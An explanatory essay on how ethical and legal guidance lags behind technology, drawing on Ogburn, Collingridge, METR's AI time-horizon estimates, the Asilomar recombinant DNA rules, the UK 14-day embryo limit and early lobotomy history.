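# How far ethical and safety guidance lags behind progress in AI and neuroscience

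## What it means for guidance to lag behind technology, and how the delay is measured

Guidance lag is the time between a technical event, such as the first working version of a device, and the guidance that addresses it. Guidance here means any published norm on how people should develop or use a technology, from a professional body's ethics report to an act of parliament. Sociologists and lawyers have argued for about a century that such norms usually come late and that the delay does harm. Many examples now come from AI and neuroscience, because laboratories in both fields keep producing abilities that lawmakers had no earlier reason to consider. The claim that norms come late is rather hard to test, because the length of the delay depends on which event marks its start and which document marks its end.

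### From cultural lag to the pacing problem

The American sociologist William Ogburn gave the idea its first well-known form in *Social Change* (1922). He distinguished material culture (tools, machines, buildings) from the laws, customs and institutions that people adapt to it. Material culture tends to change first, and Ogburn called the period of poor fit that follows "cultural lag". His main example was industrial accidents. American factories filled with dangerous machinery from about 1870, but the states began to pass workers' compensation laws only around 1910. In between, injured workers had to sue under liability rules that judges had developed for an older kind of workplace.

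Ogburn described the delay better than he explained it. David Collingridge, of the University of Aston's Technology Policy Unit, offered an explanation in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it cheaply but cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are plain, firms have built factories, customers have formed habits, and change has become slow and expensive. On this account, known as the Collingridge dilemma, even a well-staffed regulator with good intentions has no ideal time to act. Collingridge recommended "intelligent trial and error" rather than government bans on whatever cannot be predicted. This approach involves many decision-makers, flexible designs, and steps small enough that people can learn from a mistake before it becomes ruinous.

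Most lawyers now speak of the "pacing problem", the claim that technology changes faster than the law and ethics meant to oversee it. In 2009, the writer Larry Downes contrasted the exponential growth of technology with the incremental change of law. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) made a fuller case. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, contributed the evidence on speed: exponential growth in computing power, similar gains in DNA sequencing and in the resolution of brain scans, and a steep rise in nanotechnology patents. He argues that legislators write laws as if conditions will not change. The US Congress, for example, tied its clean-up requirements for smog to a particular ozone standard, in the same statute that orders the Environmental Protection Agency to revise that standard periodically.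 Congress could have foreseen that the requirements would stop making sense at the next revision.

Marchant argues that all three branches of government have become slower in recent decades. Legislatures gridlock, and agencies "ossify" because a new American rule has to pass through public notice, comment and often a lawsuit, sometimes several times, which makes officials reluctant to reopen it when the technology changes. Courts wait for somebody to bring a case and may then take years to decide it, by which time they can do little about any irreversible harm. In an extreme example from 2008, opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, who feared it might destroy the Earth, asked the European Court of Human Rights to stop it. The court refused an interim order, and a spokesperson said the judges might need several years to decide the merits.

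Most of the remedies that Marchant and colleagues collect gain speed by giving up some certainty or deliberation. A sunset clause makes a law expire after a set period, which should force lawmakers to review it, but they often re-enact it without much thought. Principles-based regulation sets the outcome and lets firms work out how to achieve it. It can cover products nobody had imagined when the regulator wrote the principles, but firms complain that they cannot tell what is allowed, and the principles can turn into rigid rules over time. US agencies can also issue a "direct final" rule without the usual round of comments, but a single adverse comment forces the agency to withdraw it, so the procedure suits only uncontroversial changes.

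The other hope is soft law, meaning guidelines, standards and pledges that set expectations but that no court enforces directly. Binding rules are laws, regulations and funding conditions that carry penalties for breach. A professional society can publish a guideline in months and revise it the following year, but the guideline may not change anyone's conduct. In the volume by Marchant and colleagues, Brian Rappert examined codes of conduct for life scientists and found that they mostly described what practitioners already did. He still thought the drafting had been worthwhile, because it made scientists discuss misuse and agree on who was responsible for what. A guideline's publication date therefore shows when a profession reached some agreement, but behaviour may not have changed at that time.

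### Five dates for one delay

Five dates describe the lag in any case better than a single figure: the technical event, the first published warning, the first guideline from an official or professional body, the first binding rule, and the day that rule began to apply. The time between the event and the warning shows how soon anyone noticed a problem. The time from the warning to the binding rule shows how long people knew of the problem before a government acted, and a long delay there is usually the stronger reason for criticism. The day the rule began to apply is listed separately because legislators often grant long transition periods, as they did with the EU AI Act.

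The measured delay depends on which technical event and which rule are chosen, as the history of motor cars shows. Karl Benz patented his car in 1886, Ford launched the mass-market Model T in 1908, and the US Congress passed its first general law on vehicle safety in 1966. That law came 80 years after Benz's patent and 58 years after the Model T. But Connecticut had set a statewide speed limit for motor vehicles in 1901. If that counts as the first binding rule, it came 15 years after Benz's patent and seven years before the Model T.

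The delay can reasonably be measured from different starting points, depending on the question. Someone asking whether lawmakers could have thought ahead would naturally start from the invention, while someone asking how long the public went unprotected would start from mass use. AI offers more possible starting points, such as a research paper, a trained model, a public release, or the hundred-millionth user. Anyone measuring the delay should name the starting event, and give two figures where two events are reasonable choices.

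Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, proposes a finer set of measurements for one field. Embodied AI means AI in a physical body, such as a warehouse robot. Liu divides the delay into three parts, each with its own clock:

- **Observational lag** is the time until a deployment and its effects on work become reliably visible. Its indicators are how often firms report, how long each report takes to appear (the reporting latency), and what share of deployments the reports cover.
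- **Institutional lag** is the response time, which runs from a verified signal to a substantive response by a public body.
- **Distributive lag** is the adjustment time, which runs from a measurable effect on wages, hours or regional employment to the arrival of support for the people affected.

Liu counts a response as ending the institutional lag only if it changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal regulatory or competition review, activates a funded adjustment scheme or delivers material support. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count. Much soft law would not meet these criteria either, which is one reason to record the dates of guidelines and binding rules separately.

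The coverage indicator reveals problems that dates alone do not. A ministry that responds within weeks to every robot deployment it hears about still governs poorly if it hears about only a tenth of them. Employment statistics have a similar gap, because they barely change when a robot takes over the carrying in a warehouse but workers keep their jobs picking and packing. As an example of how an indicator could prompt action, Liu suggests that officials open a review of such a warehouse if the robots' operating hours rose by more than 20 per cent in a year while workers' hours on the affected tasks fell by more than 10 per cent. Liu calls the thresholds illustrative, and nobody has yet used the scheme to measure an actual lag. Direct data on the deployment of general-purpose robots remain scarce, which is itself an example of observational lag.

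### How much changes during a delay

The faster an ability grows, the more it changes during a delay of a given length. If it doubles every *d* months, a lag of *L* months multiplies it by 2^(*L*/*d*). For example, a rule might need 36 months from first draft to application. In that time, an ability that doubles every 7 months goes through a little over five doublings and reaches about 35 times its starting level. One that doubles every 4 months goes through nine doublings and reaches 512 times its starting level.

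Only the ratio of *L* to *d* matters, so halving the delay has the same effect as halving the speed. Either change reduces the 512 to about 23. In this narrow arithmetical sense, writing rules faster and pacing the frontier (deliberately limiting how fast the most capable AI improves) are substitutes.

For AI, the best-known estimate of *d* comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it measures the length of task a model can complete, where length is the time a human expert needs. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and, for most tasks, averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve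 gives the model a 50% chance of success.

The original estimate, from March 2025, was that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) repeated the estimate with more tasks and found the same pace over the whole period, but a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, puts the current doubling time at roughly 3.6 months. The best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

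| Doubling time | Basis | Growth over 12 months | Growth over 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR, models since 2019 | 3.3 times | 35 times |
| 131 days | METR, models since 2023 | 7 times | 330 times |
| 3.6 months | November 2026 update, in Faisal | 10 times | 1,024 times |
| 89 days | METR, models since 2024 | 17 times | about 5,300 times |

The figures in the right-hand column are uncertain because the exponent magnifies small errors in *d*. The "seven months" is rounded from 196 days, and the unrounded figure gives growth of 48 times over three years instead of 35. For models since 2023, METR puts the doubling time between 107 and 161 days, which implies three-year growth of between about 110 times and about 1,200 times. The calculation also assumes that the trend continues for the whole delay.

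Errors in the horizons themselves matter less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, including the failed attempts that METR leaves out of its averages. A systematic error in those times could move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, because scaling all the horizons equally does not change their growth rate. An error that grew with task length would change it, and ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could cause such an error.

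A more basic difficulty is that each doubling of the time horizon does not represent the same increase in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Outside that range, difficulty climbs steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten. Leading models crossed the easier range between 2023 and early 2025, which may explain some of the apparent speed-up since 2023. METR estimates GPT-4's horizon at under four minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's at an hour. A 512-fold increase in the length of tasks does not mean that a system is 512 times as capable, let alone 512 times as dangerous.

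The measure also leaves out most kinds of work. METR's tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions and have answers that a computer can score. Real jobs involve colleagues, partly stated goals and knowledge of what has been tried before, and AI models did worse when METR made the tasks messier or judged the results as a whole. A two-hour horizon at the 50% level also doesn't mean that a model can reliably complete two-hour tasks, since half its attempts at them fail. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved around a third of the tasks near that length, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

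Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolated horizons with what OpenAI and Google report about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predict. Naam criticizes horizons inferred from other benchmark scores, not METR's direct measurements, so the gap does not refute METR. But it does suggest that *d* is larger for messy work than for tidy tasks, and regulators mostly care about what AI does in messy settings. For them, the faster rows of the table are best read as upper estimates of growth. Even the slowest row, though, implies that a three-year rule will apply to very different systems from those its drafters studied.

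### Whether the law is late at all

Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian law professor, thinks it is inaccurate to describe most of the problems as a race between law and technology. Existing law already covers much of what people do with a new technology. For example, a swindler who uses a chatbot still commits fraud. Where a statute is unclear, a judge must still decide the case, even if nobody foresaw the technology. Judges therefore adapt the common law to new technology all the time, though slowly and piecemeal.

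Bennett Moses distinguishes four legal problems that a new technology can cause. A new activity may need its own rule. Lawyers may be unsure how an old rule applies. An old rule may cover too much or too little. Or an old rule may no longer serve a purpose because the conditions that justified it have gone. These problems need different remedies, and sometimes a court ruling or a small amendment is enough. The word "lag" suggests only one remedy, which is to make more law sooner. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an article in a Harvard law journal, observes that new tools from the printing press to generative AI have prompted reflexive calls for new statutes and agencies.

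New laws written for one technology also have drawbacks. In her chapter for Marchant and colleagues, Bennett Moses lists four: such laws may leave gaps, they add another legal regime for officials to run, they assume the technology will not change, and a narrow group can shape them to its own advantage. The third drawback runs against the usual argument, because a statute drafted in haste to fit this year's technology is the one most likely to be out of date in three years. Bennett Moses would decide case by case whether to use technology-specific rules.

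Andrew Askland offers a partial reply in his introduction to the same volume. Courts resolve problems after they arise, while legislation and regulation can guide people beforehand, and both work badly when lawyers do not understand the facts. A legal system that adapts through lawsuits can do so only when someone has been injured, knows it, and is able to sue. This works poorly for harms that are spread thinly over many people or cannot be undone.

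Still, Bennett Moses is right that the absence of a statute with "AI" or "neurotechnology" in its title doesn't prove a lag. To show one, one has to identify a harm or an uncertainty that existing law leaves unresolved, and measure the delay from when it arose. Some delays turn out to be shorter by that test, but others remain because there is hardly any existing law for a judge to extend to certain questions, such as whether tissue in a dish could suffer.

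### The case for waiting

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, accepts that technology outpaces law but disputes that this calls for early control. He reads the Collingridge dilemma as the pacing problem plus an assumed remedy, that governments should take charge of technologies early in their development. He argues instead that people should be free to try new things unless someone can show a serious harm, and that the law should deal with problems as they appear. In his view, waiting lets evidence accumulate and avoids rules against dangers that never arrive. He opposes the version of the precautionary principle that makes developers prove an innovation harmless before anyone may use it, a test that hardly any invention could pass. The philosopher Max More has also criticized the principle, saying that it is very good only at stopping technological progress.

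Most defenders of early guidance do not need a principle that puts the burden of proof on the inventor. The Rio Declaration of 1992 places no such burden. It says only that, where serious or irreversible damage threatens, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

In the volume by Marchant and colleagues, Askland considers a milder form of waiting, in which lawyers ignore a new technology until it nears public use, except for matters such as consent in human experiments and dangerous materials. He gives two reasons against it. First, officials who start late have to learn a mature technology in a hurry, which can delay its introduction and so hurt the innovators too. Second, technologies become "locked in" once other systems depend on them, so it may be impossible to switch to a better design even if everyone prefers it.

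The disagreement depends largely on whether people can reverse the harm and on how quickly the technology moves. If a bad product can be withdrawn, waiting does little harm and teaches a lot. But the evidence is useful only if it still applies when it is ready. With a doubling every four months, the newest AI models at the end of a two-year study can handle tasks 64 times as long as the models it tested could. Detailed early rules would become outdated just as fast. Rapid progress therefore weakens Thierer's case but doesn't prove his opponents right. It favours guidance that is early, general and easy to revise, which is close to what Collingridge wanted.

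In 2026 the United Nations' scientific panel on AI restated Collingridge's problem as an "evidence dilemma", a phrase that the International AI Safety Report had used in January 2025. Governments may adopt useless or needlessly costly measures if they act on thin evidence, but the harm may already have happened by the time they have strong evidence. Collingridge thought a technology's effects would become clear once it was mature and widely used. That may not happen with AI, because companies replace each generation of models before anyone has finished studying it.

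## Recombinant DNA and embryo research: rules that came early

Molecular biologists agreed on safety rules for gene splicing years before anyone sold a product made with it. The British parliament limited how long scientists may keep a human embryo in a dish, and no laboratory came near that limit for another 26 years. Both cases show that guidance doesn't always arrive late, although part of each technology had no binding rules for much longer.

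### A private objection and a public pause

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have spliced together from different organisms. They cut the DNA with restriction enzymes, which act only at particular sequences. Some of these enzymes leave "sticky" ends that join to any other DNA cut the same way. In 1972 the laboratory of Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, published the first such hybrid, which combined DNA from the monkey virus SV40 with DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. By June 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had joined two plasmids (small rings of DNA that bacteria copy and exchange), each carrying resistance to a different antibiotic. They put the result into the gut bacterium *E. coli*.

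The first objection came before either experiment. Fredrickson (1991), a former director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), describes the episode in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. In June 1971 Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory telephoned Berg, who was planning to put SV40 genes into *E. coli*. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters and *E. coli* lives in the human gut, so Pollack feared that the combination might spread cancer. Berg consulted colleagues and shelved that part of the work in the autumn.

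The public warning took two more years. In June 1973 Boyer described his results at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a small research meeting in New Hampshire. Two listeners asked for a discussion of the hazards, and the participants voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences and to publish the letter. It appeared in *Science* that September and warned of hybrids "with biological activity of unpredictable nature" (quoted in Cassata and de Chadarevian, *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, 2025).

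The academy asked Berg to form a committee, whose response became known as the Berg letter. In the letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the second would join DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early in 1975. They acknowledged that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

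The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that scientists observed the pause universally. They gave up little, since the pause covered a small part of their field and lasted about seven months. Boyer and Cohen, who had the most to gain from carrying on, signed the letter. The leading researchers knew one another well enough for Berg to draw up the meeting's guest list on his own, and nobody had a product to sell. The NIH funded most American work of this kind, so a laboratory that ignored the pause risked its future grants. Advocates of voluntary slowdowns in AI can count on few of these conditions.

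Even so, not everyone trusted the Americans' motives. Charles Weissmann, who ran a molecular biology institute in Zürich, recalled that a colleague suspected the Americans would keep exploring their own early results while the moratorium kept everyone else out of the field.

### Matching containment to estimated risk

About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. James Watson, who had signed the Berg letter, now wanted to end the pause without the detailed restrictions that one working group had drafted. Andrew Lewis, a young NIH virologist, refused to sign his group's lenient report and wrote his own minority report, arguing that work with animal virus DNA should wait until researchers had safer carriers for it. A day later his group accepted much of his argument.

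Fredrickson partly credits the lawyers for the final agreement. On the third evening Roger Dworkin, a law professor, explained who might sue whom if a laboratory worker fell ill, and suggested that the secretary of labor might gain authority over the rules. This alarmed the scientists and united them. The organizers spent the night writing a statement, and at noon the next day Berg called for a show of hands on the amended version, which nobody had seen in writing. Only four or five people voted against it, including Watson and Cohen.

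The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* is based on the principle that the strength of containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible, and it sets out four levels of containment.

| Estimated risk | Main precautions | Typical experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
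| Low | No mouth pipetting, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols | Joining DNA from species that do not normally exchange genes |
| Moderate | Gloves, filtered vacuum lines, negative air pressure, weakened host bacteria | Putting DNA from mammals, birds or animal viruses into bacteria |
| High | Air locks, showers, treated waste and exhaust air, rigorously tested hosts | Making organisms that could cause severe disease or ecological damage |

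Some experiments were too dangerous even for the highest level of containment. Scientists were to put off splicing DNA from the most dangerous pathogens, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of any culture that could make a harmful product.

The physical precautions came from laboratories that already handled infectious diseases. At the meeting, the Cambridge biologist Sydney Brenner promoted a newer idea called biological containment, in which researchers would work with bacteria and carrier DNA so weakened that they could hardly survive outside the laboratory. If the physical and biological barriers fail independently, their failure rates multiply. For example, if one culture in a thousand escapes and one escaped culture in a million survives, only one in a billion does both. Safer bacteria could therefore make up for a simpler building, though the organizers insisted that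 researchers test the weakened strains before relying on them.

The risk estimates were mostly guesses. The organizers wrote that estimating would be "difficult and intuitive at first" and described the risk levels as interim. In effect, they asked for strict rules at the start and said the rules would change as later experience moved experiments up or down the scale.

The day after the meeting, the NIH's new advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The full guidelines followed on 23 June 1976 and applied from that day to the NIH's own laboratories, grantees and contractors (National Institutes of Health, 1976). They were stricter than the Asilomar statement, according to the abstract of the NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. Because scientists who broke them could lose their NIH funding, the guidelines were effectively binding.

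### Loosening the rules

Fredrickson, who became NIH director in 1975, preferred guidelines to regulations partly because the agency could revise them more easily. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* describes how he later relaxed them. By 1977 scientists had concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous gut pathogen, and no experiment had caused any harm. New guidelines that took effect in January 1979 eased the precautions for work with *E. coli*, gave researchers' own institutions more responsibility for enforcement, and set out a procedure for further changes. By then the European Molecular Biology Laboratory had built a high-containment facility in Heidelberg, which the relaxed rules soon made obsolete.

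Adam Thierer, who argues for waiting until harm appears, could fairly cite this as a case of rules against a danger that never came. Fredrickson replies that critics should judge Asilomar by what people knew in 1975, not by the later absence of disasters. That is a reasonable way to judge the participants, but hindsight is still useful for judging the rules. Researchers later did far more experiments under lighter precautions without starting an epidemic, so the first precautions for ordinary *E. coli* work were probably stricter than necessary. Because the NIH could correct them within three years, the mistake did fairly little harm. The approach comes close to Collingridge's "intelligent trial and error".

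Congress never turned the guidelines into a general law. Its members introduced twelve bills between 1976 and 1979 but disagreed over whether to impose strong penalties, trust scientists to regulate themselves, or leave the matter to local government. Companies did not depend on NIH grants, so grant conditions could not bind them. The National Library of Medicine credits the Food and Drug Administration and other agencies with making the few private laboratories of the 1970s comply, but *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes companies as outside the federal guidelines and notes that commercial work soon accounted for at least 95 per cent of the technique's use. By this account, the early rules applied directly to only a small part of later recombinant DNA work.

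Towns filled some of the gap. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed a three-month moratorium and appointed a review board that included clerical workers, doctors and a former mayor. In 1977 it passed an ordinance that required everyone to follow the NIH guidelines and banned work at the highest containment level. Some scientists resented it. Walter Gilbert of Harvard did part of his gene cloning at Porton Down, a biological warfare research site in England, because he feared delays at home.

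Gilbert's company, Biogen, nevertheless chose Cambridge for its American laboratory in 1980. It wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and its managers preferred a city that had already debated the research to neighbouring towns that might still ban it. When it emerged that Cambridge had accidentally repealed its ordinance in 1978, Biogen helped the city write a new one. By 2024, ninety communities around Boston had similar rules, and the area had the densest cluster of biotechnology research in the world. The universities may explain most of that growth, but early binding rules evidently did not drive the industry away.

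### What Asilomar left out

David Baltimore, one of the Asilomar organizers, ruled biological weapons off the agenda in his opening remarks, although he called recombinant DNA "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare". *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) reports that one working group wanted the final statement to call for a treaty against altering microbes for military purposes, but the organizers left this out. Baltimore explained that the participants disagreed over whether the issue was practical or a philosophical question about freedom of inquiry.

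By the time of the Asilomar meeting in California, the Soviet Union had already begun a secret programme, FERMENT, to develop weapons with recombinant DNA, and the meeting's resolution was unlikely to stop it. The Soviet government also joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into effect a month after Asilomar, but continued the programme. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, mark both events and note that individual scientists organized the meeting and nation states organized the convention. The scientists' rules dealt with accidents, and neither the meeting nor the treaty dealt effectively with a government that wanted to misuse the technique.

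The organizers of Asilomar also kept out wider ethical questions and limited the meeting to health hazards. When Berg presented his plans at a summer school in Sicily in 1971, the students wanted to talk about human engineering and the control of behaviour, while he would have preferred to discuss the hazards. The narrow scope of Asilomar probably made agreement possible, since 150 people could agree on safety measures such as air locks in four days, but not on the future of human heredity.

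The public had no part in the decisions either, although sixteen journalists attended. Science for the People, a left-wing scientists' group, sent an open letter saying that molecular biologists should not decide alone. Participants never formally discussed the letter, and Brenner later said that most people read it and threw it away. Fifty years later, in an interview carried by Michigan Public (2025), Alexander Capron, a lawyer who spoke at Asilomar, remembered the scientists as "mostly worked up about how exciting it will be to do the work".

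Some historians and ethicists used the anniversary to ask what harm this exclusion had done. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that Asilomar's real legacy is a model in which scientists govern themselves, which he says protects their autonomy for a while but breeds distrust in the long run. Events around Boston offer some support for this view. Somerville had never held a public debate on recombinant DNA, and in 1981 so many hostile residents turned out that a company called the Genetics Institute gave up its plans there. One alderman reminded the company's scientists that the work had frightened scientists like them only a few years before. In Cambridge, where citizens had helped write the rules, nobody came to oppose Biogen's expansion in 1982, though Biogen had also promised jobs and tax revenue, which may also explain the lack of opposition.

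Participants and their successors have since accepted part of the criticism. More than 300 people, including regulators, social scientists and artists, attended a fiftieth-anniversary summit in 2025, according to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*. Unlike the original meeting, the summit included biological weapons in its programme.

### A limit nobody could reach

The first child conceived by in vitro fertilization (IVF) was born in England in July 1978. IVF created human embryos outside the body, and no statute governed what researchers could do with them. The bioethicist Leon Kass had argued in 1971 that IVF was an unethical experiment on the child it would produce. In 1979 the Ethics Advisory Board, a US federal panel, proposed that researchers keep embryos alive in the laboratory for no more than 14 days.

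The British government appointed its own committee in 1982, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock. Its 1984 report recommended writing the 14-day limit into criminal law, and Parliament did so in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990. The Act also created a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA). According to the HFEA, researchers must stop at 14 days or when the primitive streak appears, whichever comes first. The streak is a line of cells that marks the future axis of the body. Once it has formed, an embryo can no longer normally split into twins, so some philosophers regard it as the point at which a distinct individual begins.

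Warnock's committee used biology to decide roughly where to set the limit on embryo research, and chose exactly 14 days for convenience. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) quotes Warnock's explanation that "everyone can count up to 14". She denied that the committee had picked the number at random, but she wanted a limit that any laboratory could record and any inspector could check.

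Greely (2022) points out in *The 14-Day Embryo Rule* that for most of the limit's history, nobody could keep an embryo alive outside the body for more than about seven days. This made the compromise much easier. Opponents of embryo research gained a firm legal boundary, and scientists gained secure permission for everything they were able to do. No one's grant, career or company depended on research past day 14. The limit also stayed meaningful as equipment improved because it was based on the embryo's development rather than on a particular laboratory method.

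Compliance with the 14-day limit proved very little while scientists were unable to grow embryos that long. In 2016, teams at the University of Cambridge and Rockefeller University in New York grew embryos to day 12 or 13 and then stopped. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Key Messages* reports that British researchers now destroy embryos at day 14 because the law requires it, and no longer because their techniques fail. Scientists have therefore kept to the limit even after it began to restrict their research.

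### Reopening the 14-day limit

Calls to change the 14-day limit began as soon as researchers could reach it. BioEdge reported that the philosopher John Harris proposed 21 days and that a group of American ethicists had asked in *Nature* for a re-evaluation. In May 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), the field's main professional body, dropped the limit from its guidelines, as the Genetic Literacy Project's *International guidance limiting human embryo research to 14 days has been relaxed* (2021) describes. The society set no new limit and left longer experiments to case-by-case review where national law allows them. Bristows' *Human embryo research* notes that it also called for public engagement. The change had no direct effect in Britain, where only parliament can alter the limit.

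Scientists want the extra time because they know little about development between about day 14 and day 28. After that, they can study tissue that women donate after a miscarriage or an abortion. Greely would base the limit on this gap, allowing research through the first four or five weeks, when donated embryos are very hard to obtain. His proposal has a clear end point, but people who object to the research on moral grounds would think it wrong to base the limit on what researchers need rather than on what an embryo is.

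In 2024 the HFEA recommended a 28-day limit for human embryo research, as BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* reported. On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026) proposed 30 days. Researchers who wanted to go beyond day 14 would have to justify a time limit for each project, which the HFEA would write into the licence and enforce.

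*伦理机构建议英国放宽人类胚胎体外培养限制至30天* (许, 2026), a Chinese account of the review, explains why the working group chose 30 days. The group took 18 months, consulted 110 members of the public, and considered options from a complete ban to no statutory limit. It added two days to the HFEA's figure to give researchers a better chance of seeing the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, finish closing. It also considered 56 days, by which time most of the main organs have formed, but found less public support. Robin Lovell-Badge, a stem-cell biologist in London, said that a 30-day embryo is still far from being able to feel pain.

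Hurlbut, who also criticized the Asilomar model, does not think useful results justify crossing the line. He points out that societies forbid researchers to destroy groups of neurons in a living person, even if the person consents and the experiment would certainly yield medical knowledge. The Christian Institute's *CI* called the push for an extension "a moral outrage". Parliament has not yet changed the law.

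The British limit on embryo research has not moved in the more than ten years since the experiments of 2016, whereas the NIH revised its guidelines for gene splicing in under three years. The best argument against extending the British limit is that one that moves whenever scientists reach it would offer little reassurance. A fixed number in a statute gives the public more security, but it also slows any revision, whether good or bad.

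Embryo models have no comparable early limit. Scientists grow these embryo-like structures from stem cells, without an egg or sperm, so the 14-day limit does not cover them. In 2021 the ISSCR, whose guidelines also cover brain organoids, set stricter review for models that could represent a whole embryo than for partial ones. It dropped this distinction in 2025, after improved models had blurred it. It now calls for oversight of all three-dimensional models and a defined end point for each experiment, and it prohibits placing a model in a womb or growing one towards viability outside it. At the end of 2024 the HFEA was still considering whether models needed their own law. Here, too, soft law has changed faster than statute, but unlike Warnock's limit, it has followed the experiments.

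### The five dates

| | Recombinant DNA, United States | Embryo research, United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Technical event | October 1972 (first spliced DNA) | July 1978 (first IVF birth); 2016 (embryos reach day 12 or 13) |
| First published warning | September 1973 | 1971 or earlier |
| First guideline | July 1974 (Berg letter) | July 1984 (Warnock report) |
| First binding rule | June 1976 | November 1990 |
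| Day the rule applied | 23 June 1976 | 1 August 1991 |

Binding rules for recombinant DNA came three years and eight months after the technical event, and about six years before human insulin, the first medicine made with the technique, went on sale. If the NIH's interim rules of February 1975 are counted, the delay was two years and four months. Companies in Cambridge had no binding rule until the ordinance of 1977, and those in many other places had no binding local rule at all.

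For embryo research, the length of the lag depends far more on the choice of starting event. The Act took effect 13 years after the first IVF birth, although a voluntary licensing body had been asking British researchers to respect Warnock's limit since 1985. If the lag is measured from the 2016 experiments instead, the Act came 25 years early.

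## Lobotomy and industrial hazards: rules that came decades late

Lobotomy is neuroscience's clearest case of late guidance. The surgeon cuts nerve fibres that connect the front of the brain to the rest, in the hope of relieving severe mental illness. American surgeons carried out an estimated 40,000 lobotomies, nearly all before any state regulated the operation. Unlike the scientists who later developed gene splicing, the doctors who introduced lobotomy did not pause to discuss its hazards, and no funder or regulator made them. Rules for some industrial hazards took even longer. Britain did not completely ban asbestos until a century after a factory inspector first warned about it.

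### Twenty patients in Lisbon

In 1935 the Portuguese neurologist Egas Moniz heard that monkeys and chimpanzees had become calmer after researchers destroyed part of their frontal lobes. Later that year he and a surgeon, Almeida Lima, began operating on psychiatric patients, first injecting alcohol into the frontal lobes and later cutting the tissue with a hand-held tool. Moniz published his results for the first 20 patients in 1936. He counted seven complete remissions, seven mild improvements and six patients who were no better (Porfyri and Tarantili, 2025, *A historical overview on the rise and downfall of psychosurgery*). Only months had passed since the first operation, so he could not know how long the improvements would last. *The Evolution of Modern Ablative Surgery* notes that in 1937 he described the operation as "always safe" without mentioning any adverse events.

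José de Matos Sobral Cid, the Lisbon psychiatrist who had supplied Egas Moniz's first lobotomy patients, complained at a meeting in Paris in 1937 that they had come back to him with diminished personalities. Half a century earlier, the Swiss psychiatrist Gottlieb Burckhardt had tried to calm excitable patients by removing strips of their cortex, and other doctors objected so strongly that the operations ended. Doctors had therefore stopped this kind of surgery once without any law, but they did not do so with lobotomy.

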